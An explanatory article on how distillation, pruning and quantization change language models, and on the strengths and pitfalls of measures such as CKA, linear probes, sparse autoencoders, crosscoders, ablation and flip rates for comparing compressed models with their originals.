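# What distillation, pruning and quantization keep of a model's internal structure

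## What the three methods do to a network

Distillation, pruning and quantization are the three common ways to reduce the memory or computation a trained neural network needs to run. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network (the student) to imitate the first (the teacher). Pruning deletes part of a network, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. Developers mostly judge the result by its outputs, using benchmark scores or fidelity, which is how often or how closely the compressed model's outputs match the original's, whether or not they are correct. But a compressed model that gives the same answers as the original could still differ internally. It could reach those answers by a different route, or it could have lost something the benchmarks don't test, such as an internal signal that tracks when an answer is likely to be wrong. How likely either is depends on the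 method, because the three do quite different things to the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.

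An attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a mixture of information from the high-scoring tokens to the current position. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) notes that heads often specialise in relations between tokens, while MLPs often detect particular concepts or patterns. The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the network computes as it reads a text are its activations.

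After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Distillation

The usual loss for distillation goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They put a temperature T into the softmax:

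pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i. Suppose a teacher gives three options the logits 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. An ordinary training label records only that the first option is right. The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also include its ranking of the wrong options, and a higher temperature makes that ranking easier to see by raising their probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but does so far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot.

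The student then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution p to its own distribution q, with both at the same temperature:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero only when the two distributions agree. Implementations often use the cross-entropy between teacher and student instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the cross-entropy as the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising one minimises the other.

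Soft targets penalize a student that ranks the wrong answers differently from the teacher. For example, a student with logits 4, 0 and 2 has the right answer but the runners-up in the wrong order. Its loss on the label alone is 0.14, exactly the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. Its KL loss at temperature 1 is 0.20, while the copy's is 0. At temperature 4, the student's KL loss is only 0.06. The gradients also shrink by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-target loss by T² when they mix it with a loss on the true labels. This scaling raises the student's KL loss to 0.97.

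"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained without regularization made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20. A small network distilled without any 3s in its training data still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after one bias term was corrected. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

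Distillation is more complicated for language models because each prediction depends on the preceding text, so someone has to choose where that text comes from. In the simplest version, the student reads existing documents and matches the teacher's probabilities at every token. In a less demanding version, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on those answers as if a person had written them. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even when the teacher is available only through a commercial interface.

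Song and Zheng illustrate a weakness of both versions with the example of a mathematical solution. Once the student makes a wrong step, the teacher's finished solution no longer shows how to continue. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the attempt, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's large open models, describes using this method at scale to train one student with more than ten specialist teachers for mathematics, coding and other domains. The teacher can also be the student model itself, given the solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues link this arrangement to overconfidence in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026).

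On-policy training often uses the reverse KL divergence, D(q ‖ p), which averages over the student's outputs instead of the teacher's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to any output the teacher rates as likely, so a student with too little capacity spreads its probability thinly. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher rates as unlikely, so the student can reproduce just one of the teacher's likely outputs and omit the rest. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the choice of KL direction is separate from the choice of whose text to train on.

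All of these losses constrain outputs only. Distillation on hidden states adds a term that is typically the squared distance between a layer's activations in the student and those of a chosen layer in the teacher, with a learned matrix in between if the two differ in width. Researchers have proposed this feature matching as a remedy for students that drift from their teachers internally. However, a system can use a teacher's hidden states without training the student to match them. DeepSeek's system stores the teachers' last-layer activations only to save memory, then recomputes the logits from them and trains the student on those logits. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a toolkit called KDFlow that also transfers hidden states and recomputes the logits on the student's side.

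### Pruning

Pruning needs a rule for what to delete. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Of three weights 0.50, −0.23 and 0.07 it would drop the last. The trouble is that a small weight can matter if it multiplies a large input. Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2023, therefore scores each weight by its size times the norm of the input it meets, |w| · ‖x‖, with the norm measured over a sample of text. If the three inputs have norms 1, 2 and 10, the scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.70, and Wanda drops −0.23 instead. (The literature calls such a sample a calibration set. This has nothing to do with calibration of confidence.)

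Deleting scattered weights puts zeros in the matrices without changing their shape, and ordinary hardware multiplies by zero no faster than by any other number. Developers who want a model that is smaller in practice therefore remove whole heads, whole layers, or rows and columns of every matrix. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, describes a full procedure. To choose layers, Mistral divides the norm of each layer's output by the norm of its input, averages over a large batch, and keeps the layers with the highest ratios. Inside the MLPs, it keeps the dimensions with the largest average activation. To narrow the residual stream, it uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, then projects the whole network onto those directions. This treats variance as a proxy for importance,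 so a direction that varies little would be among the first removed, even if later parts of the network use it.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, and pruning can remove whole experts from them. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative MLPs, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) cut one Qwen3 model from 128 experts per layer to 96 and then to 64, which reduced it from 30.5 billion parameters to 23.3 billion and then to 16.0 billion. Each cut took under an hour on four graphics cards. The models lost some of their ability in Lithuanian when English text guided the pruning, so the choice of sample text determines what is lost.

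### Quantization

Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarser grid. The basic scheme, round-to-nearest, sets a scale s for a group of weights and stores each weight w as the integer round(w / s). To use the weight, the computer multiplies the integer by s. With 4 bits there are sixteen codes, and a symmetric grid uses the integers from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.50, −0.23 and 0.07, the scale is 0.50/7, or about 0.071. The stored integers are 7, −3 and 1, and multiplying them by the scale gives 0.50, −0.21 and 0.07.

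Rounding moves no weight by more than half a step, here about 0.036. But the largest weight in the group sets the step, so adding a weight of 5.0 to the same group makes the scale ten times larger, and the other three weights are rounded to 0.71, 0 and 0. Practical schemes therefore give each small block of weights its own scale.

Three refinements of quantization are common. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error in the layer's output. AWQ finds the weights that are multiplied by the largest activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training so that the weights adapt to it.

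*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model whose expert weights are quantized during training. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of these weights, rounds it to 4 bits for each pass through the network, and applies the resulting gradients to the master copy as if there had been no rounding. The 4-bit weights also generate the text during reinforcement learning, so the model behaves in training as it will in deployment. It is hard to say what would count as the original, unquantized version of a model like this.

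### What each method leaves in place

Quantization keeps every weight of the original model but slightly changes its value. Each head and layer stays in the same place, so one can run the same text through both models and compare them part by part. The small changes could add up to a large difference by the last layer, so their combined effect has to be measured.

Pruning keeps a subset of the original model's parts, so we can match each surviving part to its original and identify what is missing. This is easiest when the method only deletes weights or heads and leaves the rest unchanged. After a projection such as Mistral's, the remaining numbers are mixtures of the old ones, so we have to undo the projection's rotation before comparing the two models.

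A distilled student is a different network from its teacher. DistilGPT2, which Haskins and Adams compare with its teacher GPT-2, has 6 layers to the teacher's 12 and 82 million parameters to its 124 million, so there is no given way to match their layers. In principle, a student may share nothing with its teacher but its outputs. Hinton and colleagues proposed treating a network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than as its parameter values. On that view, a student that reproduces the mapping has kept everything, but a further test is needed to learn whether it also kept what happens between input and output.

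A likeness between a student model and its teacher doesn't prove that the student inherited it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured how small language models represent the truth of statements. It compared Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning and distilling larger models, with TinyLlama 1.1B, which has the same architecture and nearly the same size but was trained without a teacher. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, reached the same ceiling of 0.831 in both. This result covers only one property and one pair of models, but it means that any network of that kind might develop the features a student shares with its teacher. A fair comparison therefore needs an unrelated model as a control.

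### How common they are, and how they combine

Quantization is the easiest to count, because people publish quantized copies under their own names. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In their sample of the most-downloaded models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, examined 66,909 models on the same site in February 2026 and found that quantized versions made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked four-fifths. When models were ranked by downloads instead, the gap was negligible. They suggest that people download a quantized copy to run a model they already know, but like the original instead.

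The use of distillation is harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues found that it had not become more popular, but their count may miss much of it, because developers now distil inside their own training pipelines and release the result as a new model. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a larger model's predictions. Mistral made the Ministral 3 models, which have 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 through repeated rounds of pruning and distillation. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two such rounds for its Mini model, with an intermediate model about half the original's size as an extra teacher.

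These pipelines train the pruned model on one to three trillion tokens, which has added abilities as well as repaired the damage from pruning. Ministral 3 14B scores slightly below its parent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (79.4 against 81.0), but well above it on the mathematics benchmark MATH (67.6 against 55.8).

Other people then quantize the result. *PRISM* (2026) lists ready-made files of Ministral 3 8B in six grades, from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2, and a similar set for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on text from its reasoning model R1. The 4-bit file of the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 8B therefore contains a network that Mistral pruned twice, distilled from Mistral Small 3.1 after each cut, and fine-tuned with a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3, before a volunteer rounded its weights. Whether the network's internal structure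 was kept depends on which model it is compared with. A comparison with the 16-bit release tests the rounding alone, while a comparison with the 24-billion-parameter parent tests every change from the first cut onward. Mistral Medium 3 is a teacher whose weights the network never contained.

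## Choosing a measure of what was kept

Two measures can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, so the choice of measure should follow from the question. Suppose the question is whether a compressed model still has an internal signal that its current answer is likely to be wrong. A sound comparison would go in this order:

1. Name the signal and say how one would recognise it. Here it is some quantity in the activations that is higher before wrong answers than before right ones. "Are the representations similar?" is too vague, because two models can agree on nearly everything except this.
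2. Choose the level, which could be single neurons, directions in the residual stream, the weights, or a circuit (the set of heads and MLP layers that carries out a task). A result at one level need not hold at another. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular without making its circuits any smaller.
3. Run both models on identical inputs. If each model writes its own text, the two are soon reading different things, and the text alone would make their activations differ.
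4. Establish a noise floor, which is the score the measure gives when the models share nothing. It also helps to know the score when nothing was lost, since for some instruments this is far below 100%.
5. Control for retraining, because developers often train a model further after compressing it.
6. Test causally, by changing the signal inside each model and checking whether the output changes.

### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

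If a teacher's residual stream has 4,096 numbers and its student's has 2,048, at least half of the teacher's numbers have no counterpart in the student. Even if the widths are equal, neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in a separately trained one, because shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs.

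Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe how a network still computes the same function if a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse. The teacher and student can therefore represent the same information with quite different combinations of neurons.

One can avoid this problem by comparing how similarly each model represents different texts. Taking the dot product of a model's activations for every pair of *n* texts gives an *n* × *n* table of similarities. The table's size doesn't depend on the model's width, so one can compare the student's table with the teacher's. This method is optional for quantized models and for models that have only lost scattered weights.

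### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, is the most common way to compare two such tables. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 when no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other. It is 1 when the two sets of activations are the same up to a rotation and an overall change of scale.

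CKA is good at finding which layers correspond in different networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts, then measured how often each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with the older methods based on canonical correlation.

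It is much worse at showing that nothing was lost. Suppose the original's activations vary along two independent directions with variances 100 and 1, and the compressed model keeps only the first. (The number of inputs cancels, so we can work with variances directly.) YᵀX has the entries 100 and 0, so the numerator is 10,000. XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, which gives a norm of √10,001, or about 100.005. YᵀY is just 100. Then

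CKA = 10,000 / (100.005 × 100) = 0.99995

The second direction, which could be the error signal, is gone. A model that kept only the second direction would score 0.01.

This happens because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves. A related measure, normalized Bures similarity, depends on the variance itself, but it still comes to 0.995 in this example. Kornblith and colleagues wanted high-variance directions to count for more because they observed that networks trained from different initializations share them. They also proved that any measure that ignores the scale of directions gives the same score to all full-rank representations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. These are good reasons to weight by variance when looking for what two networks have in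 common, but not when looking for a weak signal that one of them may have lost. An alternative is to weight by influence on the output, as Haskins and Adams do when they compare a student's components with its teacher's.

Experiments also show that CKA can miss changes in low-variance directions. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes a test in which CKA stayed above 0.999 when a small amount of noise was added only outside the directions that hold 90% of the variance. Deleting the single highest-variance direction lowered it from 1.0 to 0.27. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of lowest variance, and CKA did not change detectably until 97% of them were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier using that layer's activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing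 would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations and measures the remaining difference, detected the change when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy had fallen to 70%.

CKA can also be low when nothing important has changed. For example, if two directions have variance 1 each, multiplying the first by ten and having the next layer divide it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but CKA between the two versions is 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute exactly the same function without any guarantee of a high raw linear CKA score.

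Outliers have a similar effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical sets of activations and moved some of the points in one set in a single direction. As the distance grows, CKA falls towards a limit. If only one point out of 10,000 moves, the main factor in that limit is about 0.0001. Yet if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the move doesn't change the network's output. The researchers also adjusted networks to reach high or low CKA scores while barely changing the networks' outputs.

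Standard CKA can also be too high when there are few inputs relative to the width of the activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares a random matrix of 1,024 samples with other, unrelated random matrices, and finds that standard CKA approaches 1 as the number of columns grows far beyond the number of samples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces the same inflation in language models to the diagonals of the two tables, which compare each input with itself. In a wide network these entries are much larger than the rest, so any two tables look alike. Language models have activations thousands of numbers wide, so a comparison on a few hundred prompts may give an inflated score.

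Debiased CKA corrects for the diagonal terms and removes most of the inflation. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) argues that some bias in CKA always remains and proposes a distance that can be estimated without bias. A simpler check is to shuffle one model's inputs, so that its activations are paired with the other model's activations for different texts, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives a noise floor. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a correction based on such shuffles closely matches debiased CKA, and that the correction also works for measures without a debiasing formula. These methods don't help with the two-direction example, where CKA would still be 0.99995 with unlimited data.

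Papers also use different versions of CKA, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these give different values on the same data. For instance, some papers report the arccosine of the score, which turns 0.99995 into an angle of 0.01 radians. Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem in general, since the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that no measure was consistently the best in tests against changes in behaviour.

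### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one specified signal. To test for an error signal, one could record a layer's activation vector *h* as the model answers each of 5,000 questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The probe's score on new questions shows how much of the signal a linear readout can recover. A probe can put a large weight on a direction that varies little, so it could find the second direction in the original model above, but its score would fall to chance on the compressed model.

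Applying the original model's probe unchanged to a quantized copy tests whether the signal is still in the same place. This matters to anyone who wants to keep using a monitor built on the original. But a low score doesn't prove the signal is gone, because it may have moved to another direction. Fitting a new probe to each model tests whether the signal is anywhere in the layer, and it is the only option for a student of a different width. The compressed model will get different questions wrong, so its probe needs its own labels, which makes the two probes' tasks slightly different.

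When there are more neurons than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its score on new questions is informative. Even that score may reflect something shallow, such as long questions being harder. A probe given only the question's length and topic provides a baseline by showing how well those features alone predict the labels. An unrelated model can provide another baseline, as TinyLlama did for Llama 3.2 1B.

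More seriously, a model may not use information that a probe can decode. If no later layer reads a direction, removing it doesn't change the model's output. For example, pruning could leave an error signal intact in layer 10 but remove the weights in layer 15 that used it to lower the model's confidence. The probe would score as well as before, but the model would no longer be monitoring itself in any useful sense. Showing that a signal is available to the model therefore requires an intervention.

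### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe detects only the properties someone chose to test for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a broader inventory. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature is a direction that ideally stands for something recognisable.

One way to use an SAE is to train it on the original model, freeze it, and apply it to both the original and the compressed model. Duan (2026) did this for quantized models in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. He ran both versions on the same tokens, recorded how strongly each feature fired at each token, and computed the correlation between the two records. He counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

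As a check, he compared the original model with itself and got a correlation of exactly 1, so the procedure creates no differences of its own. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, rounded to 6 bits, survival rates ranged from 63.0% to 64.4% across three random samples of tokens. The cutoff mattered much more. With a cutoff of 0.8, 80% of features survived, compared with 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. A survival rate therefore means little without its cutoff, but rates that use the same cutoff can still be compared.

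Correlating features through a frozen SAE has other limits. Correlation is insensitive to scale, so a feature that fires at half its old strength everywhere still has a correlation of 1, even though later layers receive half the signal. The SAE also has no features for anything new in the compressed model. If the activations have shifted, features may correlate poorly because the SAE no longer detects them accurately, even though the information is still there. And the SAE can't be applied to a student of a different width.

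The alternative is to train a new SAE on each model, so that the dictionary can adapt to the compressed model, and then match the two dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) counts two features as a match if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. But SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds also disagree, and in this study fewer than 4% of their features matched. An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence that compression destroyed anything.

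Training data is part of the reason. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million, so two SAEs can rebuild activations about equally well with mostly different features. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work suggesting that the unstable features tend to fall within the same low-dimensional subspaces each time, but that SAEs divide those subspaces differently. If so, comparing subspaces would be safer than comparing single features. A minimum check is to train SAEs with several seeds on each model and compare the match rate between models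 with the match rate between seeds on the same model.

A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single dictionary trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations for the same token and produces one list of active features. Each feature has two output vectors, one for rebuilding the original's activations and one for rebuilding the compressed model's. A feature is shared if both vectors have large norms, and seems to belong to the original alone if the compressed model's vector is close to zero. The two vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, so a crosscoder also works for students whose width differs from the original's.

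Training usually penalises active features in proportion to the length of their vectors. If a feature is weak in the compressed model, shrinking its vector to zero can give a lower training loss than keeping it, and the feature then looks absent even though it is still weakly present. To check for this, one can test directly whether the feature's activations predict anything in the compressed model's activations.

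SAEs and crosscoders also share a weakness with CKA, because they are trained to reconstruct variance. In the two-direction example, a dictionary with no feature for the second direction, which carries the error signal, would still explain 99% of the variance in the original. A comparison using that dictionary could show that every feature survived even if the error signal was lost.

### Ablation and activation patching

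Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output, to see what depends on it. Borobia and colleagues ablated single SAE features. They encoded the residual stream with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result, put it back into the model and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions. Ablating features that had survived pruning changed the output no more than ablating features that had not. So a high survival rate doesn't show that pruning kept the important features.

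The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing output. Zero may be a value that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers use the component's average output instead. Undamaged components may also offset part of the damage, which is called compensation or self-repair. A small effect could mean either that the component does little or that others can compensate for its loss.

Transformers add a further complication because LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters a layer. If ablation halves the size of the vector, LayerNorm doubles what is left. Zhang prevented this by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it would in the intact model. Without this limit, circuits from the original model lost much more of their agreement with the full model than circuits from heavily pruned models did, which made pruning seem to produce smaller circuits.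 He also trimmed all circuits until they reproduced their own models equally well, since a circuit can always be made smaller by making it less accurate.

Compressed models may also be more fragile in general. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of components with their averages, the original vision transformer kept 76% of its accuracy, while versions with 70% of their weights removed kept 50 to 55%. Ablating a suspected error signal might therefore hurt a pruned model more than the original even if the signal matters equally in both. The comparison needs random ablations of the same size in each model.

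Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a logit 4 higher than "Rome". For "The capital of Italy is", the difference is −4. If we rerun the Italy prompt with one head's output copied from the France run, the difference rises to 2. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%, so that head's output carries much of the information about which country the prompt names. Repeating this for every head in the original and compressed models shows whether the same heads carry this information in both.

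Researchers can also copy activations from the original model into a quantized model or one that has lost scattered weights. If this restores a lost ability, the damage happened at or before that point. Zhang did something similar with weights, pruning 70% of them with Wanda and then restoring only those inside the circuit for one image class. Across 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

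Activations can't be copied directly from one network to another when the layer widths differ. Model stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another with a small trained layer and tests whether the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares this method with CKA. A stitching score is easier to interpret than a CKA value because it measures what the joined network can do. However, the connecting layer may learn part of the task during training.

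### Separating compression from retraining

If a developer prunes a model and then trains it for another billion tokens, comparing it with the original measures the effects of pruning and further training together. As a control, the developer can give an unpruned copy of the original the same further training. When Zhang did this, the training alone changed most of his measures of neurons and features at least as much as pruning did.

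The right control depends on the method. Plain rounding involves no training, so the original model is a fair reference. For quantization-aware training, the control should be a copy trained on the same data without the rounding. For a distilled student, the closest equivalent is a model of the same size and architecture, trained on the same text without the teacher. Few developers release one, which makes it hard to tell how much of a student's structure comes from its teacher.

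| Question | Instrument | Control | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which layers correspond, and is the overall geometry alike? | Debiased linear CKA | Shuffled inputs; independently trained models | CKA is 0.99, so nothing was lost |
| Can one read a named signal from this layer? | Linear probe | New questions; shallow cues; an unrelated model | The probe works, so the model uses the signal |
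| Do known features still fire on the same tokens? | Frozen SAE | Several token samples and cutoffs | The correlation fell, so the information is gone |
| Has the set of features changed? | SAEs retrained and matched | Several seeds on each model | Unmatched features were destroyed |
| Which features does only one model have? | Crosscoder | Direct test for the feature in the other model | The vector is near zero, so the feature is absent |
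| Does the output depend on this component? | Ablation or patching | Random components of equal number | Ablation did nothing, so the component does nothing |
| Did compression cause the difference? | Any of these | The original with the same further training | The retrained model differs, so pruning changed it |

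## Comparing outputs, and why a match proves little about the inside

Comparing two models' outputs takes less effort than fitting probes or training SAEs, and it can be done even when the networks have different shapes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguish capability metrics, which score each model on its own, from distance metrics, which compare the two models' outputs item by item. Developers mostly report capability metrics, although they usually compress a model to get a replacement that behaves like the original.

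### Scores and distances

Accuracy and perplexity are capability metrics. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability the model gave each actual next token, so lower is better. Both metrics are based on averages, and an average can stay the same while the items in it change a lot.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the example of an original and a quantized model that both score 75% on 100 questions. The quantized model could lose 15 of the original's correct answers and gain 15 others, so that only 60 questions are answered correctly by both. Changes in token probabilities can also cancel, leaving perplexity the same. If the original gives two successive tokens the probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.25 and 0.2, the products are equal and both models have a perplexity of 4.47. Dutta and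 colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a test text and found that it looked like symmetric noise, which leaves perplexity unchanged however large it is.

Distance metrics detect these changes:

- Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. In the example of the 100 questions it is at most 70%.
- Flips are the share of answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, here 30%. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the flip rate is the sum of the two transition rates, while the change in accuracy is their difference. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count. Including them would have raised the multiple-choice figures of Dutta and colleagues by roughly 20 to 40%.
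- KL divergence compares the full distributions, as in the loss for distillation. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) prefers total variation distance, which is the fraction of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Where pruning's losses fall

An average can also hide damage concentrated in a few places. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%. But in 170 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, so a few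 classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

To find the individual images responsible, they compared the most common label from the 30 unpruned networks with that from the 30 pruned ones. At 90% pruning, the two differed for 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. These images were hard even for an unpruned network, which got only 39.8% of a sample of them right, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the affected ones required telling apart closely related classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9% for the other images. Pruning therefore did the most harm on unusual and ambiguous cases, some of which had no clear right answer.

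Some of these counts are noise. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy at 76.65%, yet the same tests picked out 58 classes and 2,019 images. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would pass by chance. Removing 30% of the weights gave similar counts, 68 classes and 1,819 images. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are well above this level. Quantization to 8-bit integers affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the scheme, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. That is true of the settings they tried, but removing 90% of the weights is much harsher than rounding them to 8 bits.

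### Why flips cancel

Dutta and colleagues looked for the same kind of hidden change in language models. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested the results on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights produced a negligible number of flips. Dropping more layers or pruning more weights with Wanda also steadily increased the number of flips, even where accuracy barely moved.

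It is surprising that flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right should balance. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time. The flips balance because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

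Suppose a model with these rates answers 1,000 questions, of which the original got 600 right. Then 30 right answers become wrong. Of the 400 wrong answers, 53 change, and if a third of those change to the right option, 18 become right. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, more than a third usually change to the right option, so the gains offset even more of the losses.

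KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.981. It is less clear whether more flips mean a worse model. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers on a ten-point scale. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, but Llama 2 13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same 4-bit scheme. They attributed the rise to noise in the grading. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examined more recent models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It found that KL divergence consistently predicts how many answers will differ from the original model's, but predicts whether they will be better or worse only on some tasks and at some levels of quality.

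The number of flips also depends on how many near-ties a benchmark contains. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on grade-school mathematics problems. Some outputs diverged, even though most users would consider the two versions the same model. The difference between their logits, measured along the direction that separates the top two tokens, was about as large when the outputs agreed as when they diverged. The margin between those two tokens, however, was two to three orders of magnitude smaller in the diverging cases. Similarly, *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding that quantized and full-precision models differ most where the next word is uncertain.

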